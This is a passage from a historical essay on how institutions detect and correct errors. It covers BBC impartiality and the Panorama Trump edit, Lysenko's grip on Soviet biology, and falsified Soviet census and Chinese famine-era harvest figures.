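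The FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in 1987, arguing that it discouraged the discussion it was supposed to encourage. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa (1997) tested this by counting radio formats and found that the share of AM stations with news or talk formats rose from about 7 percent in 1987 to about 28 percent in 1995. This fits the FCC's argument, but AM stations were also losing music listeners to FM and needed something else to broadcast. The growth was mostly in opinionated talk, so it is better evidence of how much political speech the doctrine had held back than of how accurate that speech was.

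### Shared facts or a narrow range of opinion

In 1980 more than 50 million Americans watched one of the three networks' evening newscasts. People who miss this period point out that viewers argued from the same facts and trusted the people who reported them. Gallup polls found that 72 percent of Americans trusted the news media a great deal or a fair amount in 1976, compared with 28 percent in 2025.

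The political scientist Markus Prior provided better evidence in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007). When every channel showed news at the same hour, people with little interest in politics watched it because nothing else was on. They learned something, and more of them voted. Cable television let them watch films instead. Prior found that among people who preferred entertainment, those with cable knew less about politics and voted less.

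Trust is weaker evidence because it does not show that the news was accurate. Trust in Congress and many other American institutions fell over the same decades, so the decline in trust in the news may have little to do with television. The three networks also relied heavily on the same officials. In August 1964 all three reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships for a second time in three days. The second attack had not happened, but reports of it helped persuade Congress to authorise war. Viewers could not have discovered the error by comparing the networks.

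Daniel Hallin's *The "Uncensored War"* (1986) explains how journalists without a censor could keep to a narrow range of opinion. Hallin divided political subjects into three spheres. Journalists feel free to celebrate ideas in the *sphere of consensus*. They report both sides in the *sphere of legitimate controversy*, which covers roughly what the main parties disagree about. They ignore or ridicule ideas in the *sphere of deviance*. Balance applies only in the middle sphere, so a reporter can scrupulously follow the rules of fairness and still leave out a view that no leading politician holds.

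Hallin tested this on nearly 800 evening newscasts about Vietnam from 1965 to 1973. Before the communist Tet offensive of early 1968, television journalists' own comments favoured government policy by nearly four to one. Afterwards they opposed it by about two to one. He attributed much of the change to growing disagreement in Washington, which moved criticism of the war into the sphere of legitimate controversy. Journalists may instead have been responding to events, since Tet contradicted official claims of progress. Both probably played a part, but critics had been making many of the same points in 1965, when the networks gave them little serious attention.

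These two accounts of the network era are compatible. The same three newscasts could give uninterested viewers facts they would otherwise have missed, while also making it hard for anyone to notice what all three left out.

### When balance creates an error

British broadcasters also had a duty of impartiality, and in 2011 the BBC's governing body, the BBC Trust, published a review of how the BBC applied it to science. Its author, the geneticist Steve Jones, thought the BBC's science coverage was generally good. But he found that programme makers applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave too much attention to marginal opinions, notably on climate change. He caricatured the result as a debate in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, an activist says they make five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is about 4.5 but the debate goes on.

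*False balance* occurs when a producer invites two guests so as not to favour either side, and viewers conclude that the evidence is evenly divided. After a small 1998 study led British media to debate whether the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) caused autism, Ian Hargreaves, Justin Lewis and Tammy Speers surveyed the public. Just over half thought that because the two sides got equal coverage, there must be equal evidence for each. Nearly all the evidence supported the vaccine's safety. The share of young children in England who received it fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. Many newspapers campaigned on the story, so broadcasters' balance accounts for only part of the fall.

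The BBC accepted most of Jones's findings and trained its staff, but the problem came back. In August 2017 a presenter on its main morning radio programme let the former chancellor Nigel Lawson claim unchallenged that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous ten years. The BBC defended the interview, then upheld complaints about it two months later. In September 2018, seven years after the review, its head of news told staff that the BBC got coverage of climate change "wrong too often" and that they did not need to include a climate change denier for balance.

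Jones's remedy was to give views weight in proportion to the evidence for them. This requires editors to judge the evidence, or at least to know which experts to trust, and they can misuse that judgment. The BBC had also treated critics of appeasement as marginal. Its editors could judge the claim about vaccines more reliably than a forecast of what Hitler would do next, because large studies had tested the vaccine claim.

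### The Panorama edit

On 28 October 2024, a week before the American presidential election, the BBC's current affairs series *Panorama* showed a documentary called *Trump: A Second Chance?* It contained a clip of the speech Donald Trump gave on 6 January 2021, before his supporters attacked the US Capitol. The editors had spliced his remark about walking to the Capitol together with the words "fight like hell", which he said nearly 55 minutes later, so viewers saw what looked like one continuous call to violence. IBTimes UK's *Judge Refuses To Toss Trump's $10B BBC Suit* (2026) notes that the clip also left out his instruction to protest "peacefully and patriotically".

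Anyone could have compared the clip with a recording of the speech, but few viewers complained at the time. The BBC found the problem itself in a review of its election coverage, and its editorial standards committee discussed the edit in January and May 2025. BBC News defended the edit as a fair summary of how Trump's supporters had understood him. The committee passed the criticism on to the programme's makers but did not require a public correction.

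Michael Prescott, an outside adviser to the committee, left that summer and sent the BBC's board a long memorandum about this and other complaints of bias. The *Daily Telegraph* published parts of it on 3 November 2025. Six days later the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned. On 10 November the chairman, Samir Shah, apologised to MPs for an "error of judgement" and said that the BBC should have taken more formal action earlier.

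The correction thus came just over a year after the broadcast and about ten months after the committee's first discussion. In June 2022 another BBC programme, *Newsnight*, had already joined parts of the same speech in a similar way. Mick Mulvaney, Trump's former chief of staff, objected on air, but the BBC did not heed the warning.

The BBC's governance was good at detecting problems but bad at admitting them. It had a committee, an internal reviewer and outside advisers who could speak frankly, but they reported to people with a stake in the BBC's reputation. The public learned of the matter only because somebody leaked the memorandum to a newspaper that the BBC did not control. Some of the BBC's defenders saw the affair as a political attack, and pointed out that the government chooses the BBC's chairman and several other board members, one of whom had been a Conservative prime minister's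 communications director. Prescott denied having a political motive. A leaker's motives don't affect whether the clip was misleading, and the BBC agreed that it was.

### The lawsuit and the next charter

The BBC apologised to Trump but denied defaming him and refused to pay compensation. He sued in Florida in December 2025. The widely reported figure of $10 billion combined two claims of at least $5 billion each (EconoTimes, *Federal Judge Keeps Trump’s $5 Billion BBC Defamation Claim Alive*, 2026). On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz dismissed the unfair trade practices claim and let the defamation claim proceed.

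To win, Trump has to prove that the BBC knew the clip was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The judge decided only that Trump's allegations were plausible. Yeni Şafak's *US judge allows Trump’s $10B defamation lawsuit against BBC to proceed* quotes the judge's view that the edit was "not trimming around the edges but creating something different". The BBC also disputes that the documentary reached American audiences. The court gave the BBC until 1 December to respond to the surviving claim, and ordered Trump to answer questions under oath by 11 December, after his lawyers had cancelled an October session.

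According to the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026), the judge noted the BBC's apology in his ruling. If an apology can help a plaintiff, an organisation has a reason to admit less, or to admit it later. In this case, though, the recording would have shown the edit anyway.

The BBC's charter expires at the end of 2027, so the government was deciding its future during these events. In October 2026 a committee of MPs recommended a permanent charter and an end to political appointments to the board. The committee argued that questioning the BBC's existence every ten years creates "an avoidable opportunity for political interference" (Cooper-Fiske, *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*). Reith faced the same difficulty in 1926. A permanent charter would weaken this form of pressure, but ministers would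 still have a say over the licence fee.

Funding is now the more immediate problem. The committee heard that 94 percent of households use the BBC but only 80 percent pay for it. Lupa.cz's *Británie zvažuje televizní poplatky i pro diváky Netflixu* reports that the BBC's licence income fell by 26 percent after inflation between 2016–17 and 2025–26, and that ministers were considering charging households that watch only services such as Netflix. The government planned to publish its proposals before Christmas 2026. A wider fee would raise more money, but it would also remove one of the few ways a dissatisfied household can stop paying the BBC.

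## Lysenko and Soviet state science, 1928 to 1965

Unlike broadcasters, which mostly report what other people have found, the Soviet government also employed nearly everyone who did the research. By the 1930s it controlled the country's laboratories, universities, seed stations and scientific journals, and it directed much agricultural research through the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, founded in 1929. Its first president, the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds from about 50 countries in the hope of ending hunger. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, Vavilov's network already had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

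Trofim Lysenko, the son of a Ukrainian peasant, was a junior agronomist at one of these stations, in Azerbaijan. Within about ten years he was running Vavilov's academy, and in 1948 he used it to condemn genetics.

### What Lysenko claimed

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs weeks of cold before it can flower. If they sow it in spring, it grows leaves but no grain that year. In the late 1920s Lysenko found that winter wheat sown in spring would ripen the same year if he first moistened the seeds and kept them cold. He called the treatment *yarovizatsiya*, or *vernalization* in English. The method appealed to officials in Ukraine, where frost had recently killed a great deal of winter wheat. Lysenko later recommended it for spring wheat too, so that the crop would ripen before the summer drought.

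The effect is real, but Lysenko did not discover it. Borinskaya and colleagues mention earlier studies in the United States, Russia and Germany, none of which found that the treatment increased yields. Lysenko said it would increase yields greatly. He also thought it changed the plant's heredity, so that its descendants would no longer need the cold.

By then geneticists had good evidence that parents pass on traits through genes, which are carried on chromosomes. Genes sometimes mutate, but cold weather does not cause the mutations that would help a plant cope with cold. A chilled wheat plant will flower, but its seeds will need chilling just as their parent did. Lysenko's alternative, the inheritance of acquired traits, was an old idea that some biologists outside the Soviet Union still accepted. He went much further than they did, eventually denying that genes existed and claiming that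 one species could turn into another under the right conditions. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* cites the Lysenkoist claim that cuckoos hatched from eggs laid by small birds of other species.

Lysenko's evidence was often thin. In 1935 he set out to turn a winter wheat called Kooperatorka into a spring wheat, starting with two plants, one of which died. He reported success with the descendants of the other. But the gene variants that let wheat flower without cold are dominant, so one stray grain of spring wheat, or pollen from nearby spring wheat, could have produced the same result.

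### Trials that could not fail

A researcher can test whether vernalization raises yields by dividing a field into many plots and sowing a random half of them with treated seed and the rest with untreated seed from the same batch. She then repeats the trial in other places and years, because soil and weather vary. Lysenko rejected statistics and relied largely on questionnaires that collective farms filled in.

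Such reports can make a useless treatment look good even if nobody lies. Suppose a hundred farms each compare a treated field with an untreated one, and the treatment does nothing. The treated field will do better on about fifty of them by chance. If forty of those fifty farms send in their results, but only ten of the other fifty do, 80 percent of the reports will favour the treatment. Soviet farm managers had a strong reason to keep quiet about bad results, because the government had ordered them to use the method and they could be accused of sabotage if it failed.

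Better data came in 1936, when the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov and two colleagues published the results of five years of trials at about fifty testing stations. Average yields were almost the same with and without vernalization. Lysenko replied by warning that people who clung to such data might be swept away with it.

By this time farms were having trouble with the method. Workers had to soak tonnes of grain and keep turning it in sheds, and Borinskaya and colleagues note that the treatment reduced germination. But Lysenko did not depend on any one method for long, because he kept announcing new ones. A proper trial takes several seasons, so his critics were usually testing a method he had already stopped promoting.

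### Patronage after the famine

In November 1929 four leading plant scientists wrote in the national agricultural newspaper that vernalization was promising but needed comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely. In 1931 the government ordered its immediate use. Agriculture was in crisis just after the government had forced millions of peasants into collective farms, and officials wanted results quickly. Lysenko offered new crop varieties in two to three years, while geneticists offered them in four to five.

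After the famine of 1932 and 1933, the commissar for agriculture asked Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance. Vavilov did so in good faith, lending his reputation to a man whose claims he had not been able to test. Lysenko also gained a partner, Isai Prezent, who led a society of Marxist biologists and supplied the political arguments. In February 1935 Lysenko told a meeting of collective farmers that class enemies were at work in science too, and Stalin, who was in the audience, called out "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!"

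Vavilov lost the presidency of the agricultural academy that year. During the Great Purge, Stalin's mass arrests and executions of the late 1930s, the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members, including Vavilov's successor as president. Lysenko became president in 1938. The purge killed people in every Soviet institution, so these deaths cannot all be attributed to Lysenko's fight with his critics. But they left posts vacant, and the survivors had seen what might happen to anyone Lysenko called a wrecker.

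In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko complained to the head of the government, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was trying to "give the impression of science being persecuted in our country". The secret police, who had been gathering material on Vavilov for years, arrested him in August 1940. A court sentenced him to death for sabotage and spying, then reduced the sentence to imprisonment, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. Of the leading researchers at his plant institute, at least 10 were shot or died in prison, 12 spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 were dismissed by the new director.

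Even so, lock-in was not complete. Universities still taught genetics, and biologists published criticism of Lysenko until 1948.

### The session of 1948

After the war, Soviet biologists sent the party's Central Committee many letters complaining about Lysenko, and geneticists abroad called his work pseudoscience. Party officials were divided. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology* describes an April 1948 speech in which Yuri Zhdanov, head of the Central Committee's science section, criticised Lysenko for trying to suppress other approaches. Lysenko wrote to Stalin that he was being persecuted and offered to resign.

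Stalin had already taken Lysenko's side in private. Another famine had killed about two million people after the war, and Lysenko was promising to prevent more with a branching wheat he had grown from 200 grams of seed that Stalin gave him. He said it could yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800. In October 1947 he asked Stalin for help against the geneticists. Stalin replied within days that the only scientific approach in biology was "Michurin's", meaning Lysenko's. Ivan Michurin was a popular fruit breeder who had died in 1935, and Lysenko had adopted his name for a doctrine that had little to do with Michurin's work.

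Stalin and Lysenko then arranged a victory for Lysenko. In July 1948 the government appointed 35 new members to the agricultural academy without an election. Stalin edited Lysenko's opening speech himself and removed a section on "bourgeois biology". Next to the statement that all science is based on class, he wrote "Ha-ha-ha!!! And what about mathematics? And Darwinism?"

The session ran in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August before about 700 people. Of the 56 speakers, eight defended genetics or asked for both schools to be allowed to continue. One pointed out that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists. On the last day Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined his speech and approved it, so disagreeing with him now meant disagreeing with the party. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and the others did later, except Joseph Rapoport,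 who studied chemicals that cause mutations. The party expelled him, and he did not return to science for ten years.

One of the recantations, by the geneticist Anton Zhebrak, appeared in *Pravda*, the party newspaper. He wrote that he had defended his views while the party recognised both schools, but that as a party member he could not hold views its Central Committee considered mistaken. He did not mention any evidence that had changed his mind.

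### How many people lost their posts

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost the stocks of mutant flies they had bred over many years. Prezent took charge of biology at Moscow University and of the teaching of Darwinism in Leningrad.

Many accounts say that Lysenko's campaign led to the dismissal or imprisonment of 3,000 biologists. A number of this size seems to come from an estimate by Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics. Borinskaya and colleagues quote him as saying that universities dismissed 127 teachers in the autumn of 1948, 66 of them professors, and that "several thousands" of people in all lost their jobs, were demoted or had to give up leading positions after the session.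 This total includes people who kept working in lower posts and many who were not geneticists. Another estimate is that about 300 geneticists suffered such measures. Most of the known arrests and executions came earlier, between 1936 and 1941, and nobody has a full count of them. So "about 3,000" may be roughly right for careers damaged after 1948, but it is not a count of prisoners.

Losses were lower in the Academy of Sciences, a separate and more prestigious body. Its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, was Nikolai's brother. He wrote in his diary that "everything is so sad and shameful", but he publicly promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology", and in exchange the party let him conduct the purge himself.

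The changes to teaching probably lasted longer than the dismissals. Soviet students did not get a new genetics textbook until 1963, so for fifteen years the universities trained few people who could explain what was wrong with Lysenko's biology.

### The Letter of Three Hundred

Lysenko's position weakened slightly even before Stalin died in March 1953. His branching wheat failed, and in 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to print an article criticising Lysenko's ideas about how species form. After Stalin's death, the journal published more criticism and the authorities received many letters from scientists and farm workers.

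Three biologists wrote a 21-page memorandum on the damage to Soviet biology, collected signatures for it, and sent it to the party leadership in October 1955. More than 300 scientists signed it or the letters supporting it, so it became known as the Letter of Three Hundred. The signatories included three physicists who later won Nobel prizes, Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, and several leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. The new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reportedly called the letter outrageous, but he could not easily punish the people who designed his weapons. In 1956 Lysenko resigned as president of the agricultural academy.

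Several physics institutes also opened genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957, outside the control of the biologists Lysenko had promoted. These gave geneticists a form of exit without leaving the country. A geneticist who could neither publish in Lysenko's journals nor emigrate might still find a job studying the effects of radiation. Ptushenko describes how much mathematicians, physicists and chemists did to revive genetics.

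Khrushchev still thought Lysenko understood farming and kept him as an adviser. Lysenko ran an experimental farm near Moscow, where he showed Khrushchev cows that gave unusually rich milk. Around the end of 1958 the authorities replaced the editors of the botanical journal that had criticised Lysenko. In 1961 he became president of the agricultural academy again, but he gave up the post the following year.

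### The vote and the farm

Lysenko's opponents finally defeated him in a membership election at the Academy of Sciences in June 1964. The Academy's biologists had nominated his ally Nikolai Nuzhdin, but the full membership had to vote on him by secret ballot. Tamm, the biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt and the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against Nuzhdin, and the members rejected him by roughly five to one. Khrushchev was so angry that he threatened to close the Academy.

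The secret ballot let members vote against an official favourite without giving their names, a protection that was rare in Soviet institutions. It also mattered that physicists and chemists were voting, because they owed Lysenko nothing. The biologists had approved Nuzhdin, perhaps because many of them owed their positions to Lysenko.

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, for reasons mostly unrelated to genetics. Early in 1965 the Academy dismissed Lysenko as director of its Institute of Genetics and sent a commission to his farm. The commission found that the farm had better supplies of feed and fertiliser than its neighbours, and that its staff had removed cows whose milk was not rich enough. The animals were also giving less milk than before. Farms that bought breeding bulls from Lysenko had lowered the quality of their own herds.

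The two academies discussed the findings and published them late in 1965. If Konstantinov's 1936 trials count as good evidence that Lysenko was wrong about vernalization, the correction lag was 29 years. The correction was only partly a self-correction. The Academy of Sciences had voted against Nuzhdin while Khrushchev was still in power, but nobody inspected the farm until Khrushchev had gone.

Much of the old order survived. The official who chaired the 1948 session became president of the agricultural academy in 1965 and held the post until 1978. Lysenko kept a laboratory at his farm until he died in 1976. *Pravda* printed the Letter of Three Hundred, with some cuts, in January 1989.

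### Why physics escaped

In December 1948 officials began preparing a conference for about 600 delegates that could have done to physics what the August session had done to biology. Some philosophers and physicists wanted it to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", for supposedly making reality depend on the observer's mind, and to accuse leading physicists of grovelling before foreign science. The organising committee met until mid-March 1949, but the conference was repeatedly postponed and never took place.

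The usual explanation for why Soviet physics was spared is that Stalin needed an atomic bomb. Vizgin's *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) argues that physicists used their importance to the weapons programme to fend off ideological attacks. In the best-known story, Lavrentiy Beria, who supervised the programme, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether relativity and quantum mechanics were really idealist. Kurchatov answered that giving up the theories would mean giving up the bomb. According to *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), the American Spectator's review of David Holloway's history of the programme, Stalin cancelled the planned physics conference and told Beria to "leave them in peace".

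This story deserves some caution because it comes from people who repeated it many years later. There is better evidence that the bomb programme protected physics afterwards. In 1952, when a philosopher attacked Einstein in print, a group of the programme's leading physicists wrote to Beria asking for help in publishing a reply, which came out a few months later.

The bomb is only part of the explanation, though. Vizgin himself writes that physicists successfully defended relativity and quantum theory in the 1930s, before anyone knew that a bomb was possible. Fields with less military value also suffered fairly little. Pechenkin counts quantum chemistry, along with quantum physics, among the areas that did relatively well despite ideological campaigns against them. In linguistics, the state had favoured the theories of Nikolai Marr, who rejected Western scholarship much as Lysenko did. In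 June 1950 Stalin wrote an article against Marr's followers, and Soviet linguists returned to the methods their foreign colleagues used.

Physicists also had the advantage that their critics had no rival theory that promised the government anything, and their spokesman, Sergei Vavilov, was better at Marxist argument than Lysenko. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, shows how Vavilov used Lenin's distinction between technical questions in physics, which were for experts, and their philosophical interpretation, which philosophers and politicians could debate. Vavilov gave physical arguments that the new theories were true and philosophical arguments that they agreed with Marxism, and did not use either to prove the other.

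The bomb was probably still the strongest protection physicists had from 1945 on, because it gave Stalin an outside check on their work that he cared about and could not easily misread. The first test, in August 1949, worked. If it had failed, praise in *Pravda* could not have changed the result. A wheat harvest was harder to judge because it depends on rain, soil, seed, machinery and how hard people work, and Lysenko could blame any of these for a bad result.

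### Ideology, harvests or rivalry

Marxism did not require anyone to reject genetics. In the 1920s several committed Soviet Marxists were geneticists, and they argued that genes were exactly the sort of material cause a materialist should believe in. Stalin also crossed out the passages of Lysenko's 1948 speech that tied biology to class, although these were its most Marxist part. This complicates the traditional explanation for the Lysenko affair, which Kojevnikov sums up in *Games of Stalinist Democracy*. In that explanation, Stalin's government wanted a Marxist or specifically Russian science after the war and banned whatever seemed bourgeois. The language of the 1948 session certainly fits this.

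David Joravsky's *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) put more weight on farming. Joravsky argued that Soviet leaders had wrecked agriculture, wanted a quick remedy, and trusted their own judgment about what worked over scientists'. In his account, the philosophical justifications came later. In *The Lysenko Effect* (2005), Nils Roll-Hansen agreed that practical demands mattered, but gave scientists a larger share of the blame. Many of them, including Vavilov, respected Lysenko's early work on plant development, and many accepted the official view that research should be judged by its economic usefulness.

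The dates support these two historians on the early years. The government was already ordering farms to vernalize their seed in 1931, before Prezent joined Lysenko and gave his work its Marxist form. Khrushchev also backed Lysenko while relaxing ideological control elsewhere, which makes more sense if he wanted bigger harvests.

The need for food explains the timing of the 1948 ban less well, since the country had been short of food for most of the previous twenty years. Nikolai Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997) connects the timing with the Cold War. In his account, Soviet scientists belonged to rival groups that competed for jobs and money by finding patrons in the party and using its language. Geneticists did this too. Pointing to their standing in Britain and America helped them during the wartime alliance, but by 1948 their connections there made them look disloyal.

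The party's other interventions in science fit this picture of rivalry better than they fit a single ideological plan. Kojevnikov (1998) points out that biology was only one of five fields of scholarship in which the party claimed great ideological successes in these years. In his 1996 article, he lists the others as philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy, and describes hundreds of smaller disputes with no consistent winners. Scholars brought existing quarrels to the party and asked it to referee. He argues that the results depended on how the participants acted and were not fixed in advance.

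Borinskaya and colleagues disagree about biology, where they think the Cold War and the postwar famine guaranteed Lysenko's victory. Stalin's letters help to reconcile the two views. He had told Lysenko privately in October 1947 that the party would support him, but the geneticists and Yuri Zhdanov did not know that, so for months they behaved as if the question were open.

Valery Soyfer, a biologist who emigrated after losing his post, emphasised the dictatorship itself in *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science* (1994). The dictatorship better explains why nobody could undo the mistake once Lysenko had Stalin's favour than why he won it. The other accounts need a similar explanation, because governments elsewhere have also wanted quick harvests and scientists everywhere compete for money. Yet a British plant breeder who lost an argument with the ministry of agriculture could still publish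 his results.

### Famine and later harvests

The main causes of the famine of 1932 and 1933, in which around six million people died, were forced collectivization and the government's seizure of grain from people who had too little to eat. Poor harvests made the shortage worse. Lysenko did not cause the famine, since farms were then using vernalized seed on only a tiny fraction of the country's land, but the famine did help his career.

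Lysenko's effect on later harvests is hard to isolate. Yields stayed low under his influence, but collective farms were also short of fertiliser and machinery, and their workers earned very little from a good crop. Officials also inflated the harvest figures. Some breeders protected their work by lying about how they did it. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, bred a rust-resistant, high-yielding wheat by genetic methods and told the 1948 session that he owed it to Michurin.

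Soviet farmers missed the early gains from hybrid maize, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. American farmers began switching to it in the 1930s, and their yields rose sharply. Lysenko opposed inbreeding, and Soviet farms did not adopt such hybrids on a large scale until Khrushchev took an interest in American maize in the 1950s. Research also suffered, because many Soviet biologists could not study genetics openly while scientists elsewhere were working out the structure of DNA.

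### Eastern Europe and China

After 1948 nearly every communist country taught Lysenko's biology, but not to the same extent. Borinskaya and colleagues report that Bulgaria prosecuted geneticists. Hungarian scientists began criticising the doctrine in 1953, and in Poland favourable articles disappeared from the press after 1956. The doctrine lasted in Romania until the mid-1960s. East German scientists mostly ignored it, although some schoolbooks included it. Hans Stubbe, a respected geneticist, defended the scientists' research, and until 1961 they could visit colleagues in West Berlin. Lysenko's doctrine depended on Soviet backing, and it did worst where scientists had the easiest access to the outside world.

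China's government suppressed genetics from about 1949 and allowed it again in 1956, after Soviet scientists had begun to criticise Lysenko. During the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid collectivization that began in 1958, officials made peasants plant crops much too close together, partly because Lysenko taught that plants of the same species do not compete. The crowded plants did badly, but as in the Soviet Union, famine followed mainly because the state took grain based on wildly exaggerated harvest reports.

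### Epigenetics

Since about 2000 some Russian writers have tried to restore Lysenko's reputation. In 2014 his former student Pyotr Kononkov published a book, with support from a Ministry of Culture programme, that credited Lysenko with saving the country from famine. That year Lev Zhivotovsky, who worked at the Russian Academy of Sciences' genetics institute, called Lysenko a pioneer of epigenetics.

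Epigenetics is the study of changes in how genes are switched on and off that do not alter the DNA sequence. Vernalization is a well-studied example. In thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often use, cold gradually shuts down a gene that prevents flowering, and the gene stays off after the weather warms up. But the plant resets the gene when it makes seeds, so the next generation has to go through the cold again, contrary to what Lysenko had claimed.

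Some epigenetic changes pass from parent to offspring, especially in plants, though they tend to be less stable than ordinary genes. These changes give Lysenko little support. They act on genes, which he said did not exist, and biologists can recognise them only by comparing DNA sequences and running controlled experiments. Even if Lysenko had guessed right about a particular plant, he could not have known it from his questionnaires and his one surviving stalk of Kooperatorka.

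## Government statistical agencies, 1937 to 2026

Soviet leaders needed honest harvest figures to judge Lysenko's promises, and the statisticians who compiled them worked for the same government as the geneticists. A national statistical agency counts things that nobody could count alone, such as a country's people, prices, jobs and output. Most countries have only one, because a census is expensive and few households would complete two. Governments use the agency's figures to set pensions and plan schools, but voters and rivals also use them to judge the government, so the people who pay the statisticians usually care what the figures show.

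### The Soviet census of 1937

In January 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. His statisticians put it at 160.5 million and estimated that it had fallen during 1933, a famine year. One of them, Mikhail Kurman, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin had added about eight million on his own initiative (cited in Tolts 2001, *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*). When the head of the statistical administration raised the matter, Stalin replied that he himself knew which figure to give. In 1935 he claimed that the population was growing by about three million a year. Together these claims implied about 177 million people by the start of 1937.

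The census of 6 January 1937 counted 162,003,225 people. Ivan Kraval', who by then headed the administration, reported this figure to Stalin and Molotov on 11 February and tried to present it favorably. He pointed out that the Soviet population was growing faster than that of England, Germany, France or the United States. He said that careless records of births and deaths at local registry offices had led his staff to expect too many people. He attributed losses in the farming regions partly to the resistance of *kulaks*, or richer peasants, to collectivization. The published extracts from his report do not mention the famine.

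Within months the police had arrested Kraval' and his main census experts. In September the government annulled the census, and *Pravda* printed a statement accusing the organisers of "crude violations of the principles of statistical science" (quoted in von Geldern, *The Lost Census*). According to Tolts, the state executed three successive heads of the statistical administration during the Great Purge.

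The 1937 Soviet census was a good one. Later demographers have raised its population total by only about half a percent, and Merridale (1996), in *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule*, calls its information exceptionally thorough and complete. Merridale thinks the government suppressed the census mainly because it pointed to the famine deaths. The result on religion was also unwelcome, since more than half of the adults who answered that question said they were believers.

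### The census of 1939

The next census came two years later. Andrei Volkov, a Soviet demographer with unusually good access to the records, wrote that it found 167.6 million people, but the official result was 170.6 million. Tolts, in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*, explains that the organisers added people from "control forms", which were meant to catch anyone the enumerators had missed but probably counted many people twice. They then raised the total by one percent for a supposed undercount.

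Kazakhstan and Ukraine had lost so many people in the early 1930s that a true count would have been embarrassing, and northern and eastern Russia had a conspicuous number of prisoners. To hide both, the organisers also sent 758,743 census forms from Russia to be counted in Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Tolts believes the forms belonged to prisoners in Russian labour camps. Those sent to Kazakhstan accounted for 6.1 percent of its official population.

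The count was inflated by less than two percent overall. Davies, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *The Soviet Population and the Censuses of 1937 and 1939*, describe the manipulation as relatively minor and say that Stalin and Molotov had to be persuaded to accept the result. Even after two years of arrests, the new statisticians could inflate the count only so far, and their total still fell short of Stalin's earlier claims, which would have put the population at 183 million by then.

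Outsiders struggled to detect the fraud. In 1951 an émigré who had run a regional statistical office wrote, under a pseudonym, that the organisers had used the control forms to inflate the total. Another émigré, the economist Vasily Marchenko, replied that falsifying a census total was too complicated and risky even for Soviet statisticians. Most specialists agreed with Marchenko until the archives opened. The government kept the results of the 1937 census secret until the late 1980s, so the correction took about fifty years.

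Later Soviet officials often preferred to publish nothing. Infant deaths rose from 26.4 to 31.4 per 1,000 births between 1973 and 1976, and the statistical administration stopped printing the rate. Foreign demographers noticed the gap in the tables and asked about it, which they might not have done if the administration had printed a plausible false number.

### China's harvest of 1958

Stalin's officials falsified the 1939 total at the top, but in China during the Great Leap Forward, false figures began in the villages and grew as they passed up the hierarchy. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, a claim for rice in Guangdong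 had reached about 450 tonnes per hectare, or 45 kilograms from every square metre.

Each level of government collected reports from the level below and passed them on. An official who cut an implausible figure would look less successful than his neighbours, and in 1958 the party was removing people for excessive caution. Small exaggerations compound in such a system. If officials at five levels each add 15 percent, the total that reaches the capital is twice the true one. Fan and colleagues have figures for 22 provinces, all of which overstated their 1958 harvest. Jilin's was the smallest overstatement, at 13 percent. Sichuan reported twice its true output, and Shandong reported about four times its own.

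The central government had few other sources of information. It had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage, and it controlled the press. Local officials staged the scenes that touring leaders saw. *The Great Famine* adds that the upheaval had effectively dismantled the government's statistical service.

In December 1958 the party's Central Committee announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes, twice that of the year before. In 1959 it cut the figure to 250 million. The table compares the official claims of the time, listed in *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962), with the figures China published around 1980. Those later figures, and the share of each harvest the state collected, come from Bernstein's *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (1984).

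| Year | Harvest claimed at the time (million tonnes) | Later official figure (million tonnes) | Share the state collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 185 | 195 | 28.4% |
| 1958 | 375, then 250 | 200 | 31.2% |
| 1959 | 270 | 170 | 45.4% |
| 1960 | none published | 143.5 | 39.1% |

The later series has a higher figure for 1957 because it defines grain a little more broadly. The last column overstates what peasants lost, because the state sold some of the grain back to villages that had run short. Even after these sales, the state kept more than 28 percent of the 1959 harvest, compared with 15 to 20 percent in most years.

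The false figures also led to smaller harvests. Party leaders worried about what to do with all the grain they thought they had, and Mao proposed sowing less. The area sown with grain fell by about a tenth in 1959. China exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain that year, more than in any other year of the 1950s and 1960s. Between 16 and 30 million people died in the famine.

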